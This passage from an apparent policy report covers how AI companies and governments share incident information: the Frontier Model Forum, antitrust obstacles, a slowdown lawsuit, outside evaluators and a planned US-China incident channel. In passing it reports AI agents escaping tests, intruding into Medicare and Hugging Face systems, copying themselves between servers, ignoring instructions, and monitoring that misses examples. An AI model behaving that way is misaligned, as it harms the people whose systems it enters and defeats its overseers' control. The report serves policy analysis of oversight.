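The Forum's public descriptions don't explain how a member submits an item, how fast it reaches the others, or whether the sender can keep it from a particular competitor. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a commenter on an AI safety forum complained that the full agreement wasn't public, so they couldn't tell whether or how anyone would enforce it.

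The published results contain just as little detail. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had improved their models' security as a result. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It did not say how many items members shared or how many flaws they fixed, so outsiders cannot tell how active the exchange is.

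The Frontier Model Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and it doesn't want companies that join an exchange to become legally required to report. Six companies could therefore discuss a serious flaw among themselves without any authority hearing about it.

### The developers outside it

The Forum's six members are all American. They do not include any start-up or SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (August 2026). The Forum plans to try sharing with some non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but a Chinese company seems very unlikely to be among them.

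One reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to their models on an industrial scale. The Forum's members therefore see these laboratories as a threat to warn each other about, and would probably not want to share information with them. The Forum's director also told Congress, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), that companies need clearer guidance on export controls as well as antitrust law. A lawyer could reasonably worry about sending a foreign developer details of an American model's weaknesses.

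However, leaving Chinese developers out also has a downside for everyone else. Meserole explains that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. Just Security reports his estimate that distillation has helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. If that estimate is right, Chinese developers will encounter many of the same dangerous behaviours within six months, without having received the warnings.

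### Which exchanges are lawful

American companies often blame antitrust law for how little they tell each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning that they accept no justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The table applies these standards to AI safety, drawing largely on *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026).

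| Exchange | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warning a rival about a jailbreak or a faulty test environment | Low | Nobody agrees to build or sell less |
| Testing each other's released models | Low | The products are already on the market; OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Uncertain | Each company learns about the other's future products |
| Agreeing to pause development after a dangerous test result | High | A court could treat it as a deal to restrict output |

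Most incident warnings belong in the first row, so antitrust law is a poor reason to withhold them, but getting permission to send them is difficult. Just Security describes researchers who find a problem affecting other companies' models but don't contact those companies because a legal review would take too long. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which lawyers had been able to cite. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal, but an answer often takes months.

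Meserole told Congress that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. This is striking because the companies have an obvious shared interest in stopping it. Still, the Just Security article was written by people who helped shape a bill that would relax the law, so it is not a neutral source. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

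The two agencies are writing new guidelines and asked for comments in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among those that urged them to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. He wanted the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the work could begin without an antitrust exemption or new legislation, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. OpenAI then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

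Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which leaves subscribers with less for their money. They want an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on press reports and public statements, not leaked emails or secret meetings, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

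The complaint treats Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs don't, however, claim that the safety concerns are fake, or object to one company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. Whatever the court decides, the complaint will probably discourage executives from asking in public whether a safety conversation is legal. In early October the case was at an early stage, and the court had not yet certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

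The suit concerns the pace of development, and a warning about a faulty test doesn't slow development. A company could make that distinction clearer by keeping incident reports out of any meeting about release dates.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate their releases for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed out that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). In that case, engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that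 defence.

The Chamber published no tally of the answers, and it asked about a coordinated slowdown, the hardest case in the table. The answers are therefore little guide to how the law treats ordinary warnings, though experts who thought existing law could handle a coordinated slowdown would presumably think it could handle sharing information about a jailbreak even more easily.

A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed their request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

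Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they would model it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could require its members to share incidents, which the Forum's voluntary agreement does not.

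### The legal shelter for cyber threats

Companies once also cited antitrust law as a reason not to share information about hackers. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law did not bar legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Just Security explains that the announcement could not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, so Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

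The Act says that companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other respond, for cybersecurity purposes, though price-fixing remains illegal. It also protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, exempts what they give the government from public records requests, and limits how regulators can use that information against them. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

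Part of an AI incident report could qualify as threat information under the Act. If an agent breaks into a server through an unknown software flaw, a description of the flaw clearly qualifies. An account of why the agent ignored its instructions is much harder to fit into that category. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research by AI laboratories, but would rather have Congress say so. The Just Security article says flatly that the Act does not cover the new risks.

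The Act's protection has not been reliable either. Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and let it expire at the end of September 2025. It revived the Act that November, in the deal that ended a government shutdown, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Companies faced three expiry dates in about a year, and the Act will cover sharing after the last of them only if Congress renews it again.

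Legal protection did not guarantee use of the government's automated system for sharing threat indicators. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of indicators passing through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One important federal contributor had stopped sharing, and the agency in charge had no strategy for recruiting others. The audit doesn't measure what companies told each other privately, which may matter more, but it suggests that an AI safe harbour would not fill a database by itself.

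A bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would extend similar antitrust protection to AI. Its six categories of risk include distillation by China and "substantial reductions in the ability to oversee or disable AI", a category that could well cover a breakout. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. Just Security describes the protection as applying to antitrust claims, so someone whose database an AI agent had entered could presumably still sue.

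### What companies publish about use

AI companies tell the public more about how people use chatbots than about anything else. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and academic co-authors, classified a sample of about 1.1 million conversations and found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. The researchers used automated classifiers instead of reading the messages themselves. The study excluded business customers and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations.

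Anthropic's researchers described a similar method in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system discards groups with too few people, and another automated check looks for private information before an analyst sees anything. The analyst might learn that many people ask for help with tax forms, but not who they are or what they earn.

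Grouping conversations by topic and leaving out groups below a minimum size protects users well, but it is badly suited to finding incidents. Suppose the minimum is 100 people, and a coding agent wipes the files of 60 customers in a month. Their conversations could be merged into a larger group about managing files, or left out altogether. Lowering the minimum would reveal more incidents but also make it easier to identify the people involved. A company can avoid this trade-off by searching for a particular failure and publishing only the total.

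In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 1.2 million of about 800 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A health ministry can learn far more from a figure like this than from a handful of cases, and publishing it exposes nobody's conversation. But OpenAI chose the definition, built the classifier and decided to publish, and an outsider could not check the result.

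Companies also publish reports on people who misuse their models. Meserole cites one from Anthropic about unskilled criminals using AI to write and sell ransomware, and one from Google about malware that used AI models to write harmful code as it ran. In these reports, the wrongdoer is a customer or a foreign spy. Companies seem less eager to publish when the model itself misbehaved, as the German wiki showed.

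The European Commission's questions about monitoring and GovAI's proposed duty to keep data both go beyond what these publications offer. For agents, useful data would include how many tasks they ran, which tools they could use, how often they exceeded their permissions and how often a person stopped them. Some academics have collected their own data instead. *WildChat* (2024) offered people free access to a chatbot in return for permission to keep their conversations, and gathered about a million. People who agree to this are unlikely to be typical, and they may leave out anything they would mind a stranger reading.

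AI companies keep the underlying logs private, along with most information about how businesses use AI. This secrecy partly protects customers who have done nothing wrong and partly the developer's knowledge of which products sell. Companies share even less data on their own internal agents. Most of the known breakouts happened in testing, so even complete statistics on the public's use of ChatGPT and Claude would not have included them.

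### Open-weight models

Developers have no logs from open-weight models that other people download and run, so they cannot detect or count failures. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting should therefore cover the whole chain of companies that put a model to use. For instance, a cloud provider that hosts an open model, or a business whose agent runs on it, may have records that the developer lacks.

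In a June 2026 experiment, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, no AI company could detect it in its logs, report it or switch it off, so the first report would have to come from a victim.

Matias and Zhang also object to laws that identify risky AI by the computing power used in training, as New York's does. A less capable model with access to a bank account can do more damage than a highly capable one that only answers questions. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting instead. Their proposal makes sense, but it would cover a huge number of small businesses, many of which have never heard of incident reporting. The memo therefore recommends infrastructure that makes reports cheaper to file.

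Outsiders can measure some of this from public sources. According to Matias and Zhang, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and half of the downloads were of tools meant for unconstrained environments. But download counts don't show whether anyone ran the tools or what went wrong if they did.

The blind spot will matter more as open models improve. Just Security cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months in mid-2026. Open models may soon do unmonitored what closed models do today under their developers' monitoring.

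### What outside evaluators can see and say

An evaluator can see evidence that a company won't publish, and that evidence sometimes changes the evaluator's assessment. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

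Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. It also deserves some credit for showing them to METR, which then voiced its criticism publicly. Still, anyone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring. METR could tell its readers this but couldn't show them the examples behind its view.

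Evaluators also depend on a company's staff to tell them where to look. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

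Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers passed on and what they had permission to say. OpenAI may be right that they broke a rule, but the rule may still be too strict for people who work with an outside evaluator. The three said in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI didn't intend that, cautious employees may now consult a lawyer before answering METR's questions.

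California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who disclose a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR among these recipients.

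## The US-China channel for AI incidents

Chinese developers do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so if an agent from a Chinese laboratory gets into an American network, or an American agent gets into a Chinese one, the warning will probably have to pass between the two governments. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such warnings. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was open, and their earlier hotlines often failed when officials most needed them.

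### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry, and the two sides never announced a second round. In Lima that November, however, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

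Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work.

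China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Diplomats and security officials had held the earlier talks in Geneva. Moving AI into the trade talks helps because those talks were already in their eighth round and the officials knew each other. It also puts incident warnings on the same agenda as tariffs.

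Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the outcome late on the 25th, and China's State Council published its own on the 26th. ChinaTechNews quotes both texts, which match almost line by line.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
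| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's text and the state news agency's announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), both use "AI". The difference is probably harmless because the Trump administration uses its term for all AI. But most people understand superintelligence as AI far beyond human ability, and an official who read the American text literally could conclude that the channel does not cover an ordinary coding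 agent deleting files.

The dates also differ slightly, so a session in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. The two texts agree completely on the channel itself, and neither specifies what counts as an incident, how soon a warning is due or which agency sends it.

On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed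 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement he described goes further than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but his account is an American official's summary, not a joint text.

The leaders' discussion of AI could loosely count as the promised November exchange, but comparing testing methods requires technical staff, and neither government appears to have announced a session for that. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still listed the next dialogue as due that month. As of early December, the working-level dialogue has probably either not met or met without publicity, and the channel is probably not yet open. Trump and Xi expect to meet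 again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the two sides have not settled

American officials have described the threshold for an alert in different ways. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November he spoke of "serious incidents". The September texts refer only to "incidents".

If an American company's agent got into a Chinese province's health insurance website and copied some non-public files, much as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, that would clearly be an AI incident. But it might not be a serious one, and it would be hard to call it a threat to China's national security until somebody knew what the files contained. An American official who wanted to avoid an awkward call could interpret the channel's terms as not requiring one.

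According to EconoTimes, Bessent said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about incidents involving its own models. Such warnings would help little if a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals. China's government might not know about the attack, and the Americans would know about it without a Chinese warning.

It is also unclear who would receive a warning. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the arrangement, but neither the US Treasury nor China's trade officials normally deal with runaway software. In the United States, NIST, the NSA and CISA take voluntary reports, while the White House has asked an official at the Department of War to design another process. A warning from Beijing that reached the Treasury might therefore pass through several offices before anyone could act on it. Even within Australia's government,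 the warning about Medicare took four days to get from one agency to another.

Companies have no announced role in the channel, although they hold the logs. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, considers their absence a key gap. He thinks the channel is an easily achievable confidence-building measure but doubts that the governments will use it effectively.

A government that received a warning could alert its own companies and search its networks, but the sender might object if the warning then appeared in the press. The recipient would also want proof if it were told that one of the sender's AI agents may be in its power grid and that nobody ordered it there. Without an agreed way to ask follow-up questions, the recipient's security services would have to decide by themselves whether to believe the message.

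### Why earlier lines failed

Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin had a direct phone line from 1998. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States called the bombing a mistake, but American officials could not get their Chinese counterparts on the phone. Clinton and Jiang did not speak until 14 May.

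On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. American diplomats again spent hours calling Chinese officials who did not answer.

Both cases are closely relevant to AI because the American side wanted to say that it had not intended what happened. The equipment worked, but there seems to have been no Chinese official with the authority to respond before the leadership had settled on a position. In a system that punishes unauthorised statements, the safe choice for an individual is not to answer. Getting a response would probably be harder in an AI incident, because the people on duty might also not understand what had happened.

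In 2008 the two defence ministries set up the Defense Telephone Link, a secure line between their senior officials. A caller has to give 48 hours' notice, which allows time to find an interpreter and agree on talking points. That may suit a scheduled conversation between ministers, but OpenAI's agents carried out their whole attack on Hugging Face within about three days. An agent that copies itself between servers could do a lot of damage while two governments arranged a call.

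The line also fell out of use for political reasons. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues and did not answer calls from American defence leaders. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon asked for a call straight afterwards and China refused, saying later that the American action had not created the right atmosphere. High-level military contact resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

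Faster equipment or a shorter notice period would help with a two-day delay, but not when one government has decided that silence is a useful signal. The September agreement included a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so officials on both sides evidently know that the existing lines are inadequate.

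### A dialogue built on routine

IAPS, the think tank that proposed routine exchanges between the two countries, would surround the emergency line with a standing body, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. It would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
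- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

These functions depend on each other. Officials cannot agree on when to send a notice until they have agreed on what an incident is, and they will find it hard to review an incident with people they have never met. Sharing routine information also lets them practice when little is at stake. A duty officer who has exchanged many routine messages with a counterpart in Beijing is more likely to know whom to call in an emergency and to get an answer.

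A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists, which would cover military and non-military matters. IAPS's researchers want civilian bodies to host the AI channel and technical notices to be voluntary. Incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous drone straying towards a ship, would go through existing defence channels, which the two governments would adapt.

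Civilian hosts make sense for most of the 2026 incidents, in which a company's software got into somebody else's computers. A military host would have good reason to ask first whether the intrusion was an attack. Keeping notices voluntary makes it easier for both governments to join, since neither has to prove that it has reported everything. But as with domestic voluntary disclosure, nobody has to report an embarrassing incident.

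The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries signed in January 1998. Naval and air officers meet regularly under it to discuss how their ships and aircraft behave near each other. It gave the two sides a forum to discuss the Hainan collision, at a special session in Guam that September, but it isn't a hotline and didn't get anyone to answer the phone immediately after the collision. IAPS concludes that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them.

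*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise emphasizes regular contact. But China suspended the maritime consultations in August 2022 because of Pelosi's trip, even though they were regular and narrow and both navies had an obvious interest in avoiding collisions. The consultations resumed in April 2024, which is perhaps the better argument for the design, since a body with a name, a membership and a schedule is easier to restart than an informal arrangement.

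### The case against the channel

The history above suggests that Beijing would suspend the AI dialogue in the next quarrel over Taiwan. China's foreign ministry has called the dialogue integral to its vision of a stable relationship with the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026), so AI talks may depend on the state of the relationship as a whole. A purely technical exchange between two computer emergency centres would probably attract less attention and might survive longer.

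China might also ask for concessions in return for staying in the channel. There is a precedent from June 2023, when China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, declined to meet his American counterpart in Singapore, and Beijing indicated that US sanctions on Li stood in the way. If one government values a channel highly, the other has a reason to threaten to suspend it. The best protection is probably to keep the channel modest and routine enough that suspending it wins no concessions.

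Events in November offer some evidence against both fears. On the 16th, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump and, by Bessent's account, agreed to the principle about military AI. But this evidence is limited. There has been no public sign of the working-level dialogue since, and the chip rules could be one reason.

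The controls also give Chinese companies a specific motive to keep quiet. A thorough incident report includes where a model was running and on what hardware. If it was running on restricted chips in a rented data centre in another country, the report could lead American officials to that data centre. A report could also reveal that a developer had trained its model on the outputs of an American one. On 8 September three US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to do this, which China called groundless. American companies can report control incidents to several agencies, including the NSA, and a Chinese laboratory would hardly want its failures to reach the same people. A short warning that left out the hardware and the training would avoid most of the problem.

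Bessent argues that cooperation on these risks can continue alongside competition. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said were being used in cyberattacks. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees this "zero sum" attitude as the main problem, but he expects some room for cooperation on a few common interests.

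Intelligence agencies also object that a recipient could exploit a flaw described in a notice before the sender has fixed it. Both governments run large hacking operations, so neither can easily promise that only its defenders will read the message. The wider conflict between transparency and security limits how much either side can prove. The agencies' objection is weaker for a first warning, which may need to contain only the affected network, the time and a request to look.

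Some American officials worry instead about where the talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also quotes his rejection of "a globalist scheme of control". An alert line alone seems far from global governance, but the distinction becomes harder to maintain once the two sides start agreeing on which incidents a government must report and what happens if it doesn't.

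### What China could report

Chinese law already gives the state more incident data than federal law gives Washington, though Americans debating the issue often treat China as having nothing to offer. Since 1 November 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, has applied rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident classed as "relatively major" or worse, and most other network operators have four. A leak of more than a million people's personal data qualifies. Operators must submit a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

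The rules also let the authorities reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took reasonable precautions, reported properly and worked to limit the damage. This is a kind of safe harbour, but it depends on official discretion, so a nervous company may not want to rely on it.

China's reporting deadlines are far shorter than California's, and no US federal law clearly sets a deadline for reporting agent breakouts. Chinese officials may therefore learn of a serious incident at a Chinese company long before American officials would learn of a similar one at an American company. American officials would then have less to share through the channel.

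The Chinese rules concern harm to networks, data and the services that depend on them. They cover software faults as well as attacks, so an incident in which an agent disabled a hospital's records would plausibly count. If an agent escaped a test but did little measurable damage, the incident probably would not reach the reporting level, and the Hugging Face breach might have fallen below it too. The rules are also aimed at the operator of the affected network, so if a Chinese agent got into a server in Singapore, it is less clear that the agent's developer would have to tell anyone.

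China's general emergency plan, which the Communist Party and the State Council revised in February 2025, lists AI security incidents among the emergencies officials should prepare for. The plan sorts emergencies into four grades, and reports of the worst go up through local governments to the State Council. It covers emergencies of every kind and does not give a technical definition of when an AI system is out of control.

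Several bodies would have a claim to the Chinese end of the channel:

- The Cyberspace Administration receives cybersecurity reports and regulates AI services offered to the public.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology collects reports of software flaws, which makers must file within two days.
- The Ministry of Public Security investigates computer crime.
- CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, handles technical response and already deals with its counterparts abroad.
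- The foreign ministry led the Geneva talks, and the commerce ministry speaks for the trade mechanism that now includes AI.

CNCERT seems the natural technical contact and the foreign ministry the political one, but the choice of trade officials for the first round suggests that Beijing may decide otherwise. More than one of these bodies would probably have to agree before China could warn Washington, which would take time.

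Chinese companies cannot easily warn Americans without going through the state. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid anyone from disclosing an unpublished software flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agent escaped through an unknown flaw in American software, the laboratory could report the flaw to the software's maker, but not to a US agency or a rival such as Anthropic. A government channel therefore matters more for warnings from China than for warnings to China.

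### What Chinese commentators want from it

Official statements have been general. In Washington, Xi spoke of jointly guarding against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", a phrase that describes criminal use better than malfunctioning AI agents. Two days after the agreement, Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, said that China wanted to keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

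Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, has been much more specific. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on what the November talks should cover, it wrote that people close to the Chinese negotiating team had run short of time in September and planned to take up concrete questions at the next session. It wanted the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it fails to. It argued that nobody can build up a record of cases without these reports, or learn how the risks develop without that record.

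Most of this closely resembles the IAPS design, including starting with definitions. The two differ on enforcement. IAPS would keep technical notices voluntary, while Yuyuan Tantian wants constraints on a side that doesn't meet its commitments. Kratsios seems unlikely to accept that. It is also hard to see how the constraints would work, because one side would first have to discover that the other had hidden an incident.

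Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a more modest case for the channel. He told Lim and Kok that the two countries need only recognise that they share some vulnerabilities, and do not have to trust each other first. He would start with named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, so that officials can clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. These steps would address much of what went wrong after Belgrade and Hainan, and the two governments could take them without resolving their dispute over chips.

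Other Chinese commentary links the two subjects. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), from the state-run site China Economic Net (中国经济网), welcomed the dialogue as a permanent platform for managing risks and reducing misjudgement. It also criticised technology and trade barriers for raising the cost of innovation and leaving less room for cooperation. This suggests how a Chinese negotiator might bring up trading incident reports for chips, though the article doesn't demand such a trade.

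Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that because progress in Washington is slow, California could go first, building trust and a framework for others to adopt later. The state has a reporting law, but its high threshold and its limits on who may see the reports would leave very little to send to Beijing.

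## Attempts at a multilateral system

A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, whose government learned of the Medicare intrusion from an email to a public inbox. Larger groups of countries have been trying since 2023 to agree on how to handle AI risks, and many of their recent statements mention incident reporting. They have produced shared definitions, joint tests and a database built from news stories. But as of early December 2026, governments appear to have no multilateral system for sharing incident reports with each other.

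### Four summits

The best-known effort is a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain.

| Summit | Who signed the main statement | Notable absences | What it offered on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | — | A general call for developers to be more open |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Separate promises by 16 companies to share sensitive safety information with "trusted actors" |
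| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | United States, Britain | Very little |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | — | Separate promises by companies to publish aggregated data on how people use AI |

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for almost opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. China's reasons for not signing in Seoul are less clear.

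The United States rejoined in New Delhi, but the text was voluntary, and the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI outright there. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, did stress the importance of coordinated transparency and incident reporting at a summit session with officials from Singapore, Malaysia and the World Bank, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

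The companies' promises in Seoul are the closest any of the four summits came to a reporting duty. The "trusted actors" mentioned in those promises include a company's home government. OpenAI, which signed, could therefore have kept its promise by telling American officials about the Medicare intrusion and leaving them to decide whether to tell Australia.

### The network of institutes

The Seoul summit also led to a network of government institutes that test AI models. The British government said at the time that the network's members would monitor AI harms and safety incidents and share information about models. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.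 The new name leaves out "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names.

Its members have mostly worked on testing. They have held at least three joint exercises, in which several institutes ran the same tests on the same models and compared results. The first was a small trial on one of Meta's open models. The second, which Singapore and Japan helped lead, checked whether safeguards work in ten languages. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes the two countries launching a joint report at the Paris summit. The third exercise tested agents, including whether they leak sensitive information or help with fraud and hacking.

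These exercises are useful for incident reporting because two governments can't compare incidents if they measure a model's behaviour differently. But there is no public sign that the institutes regularly exchange incident reports. That seems a missed opportunity, because their staff run similar tests and would want to know if another institute's test environment was faulty.

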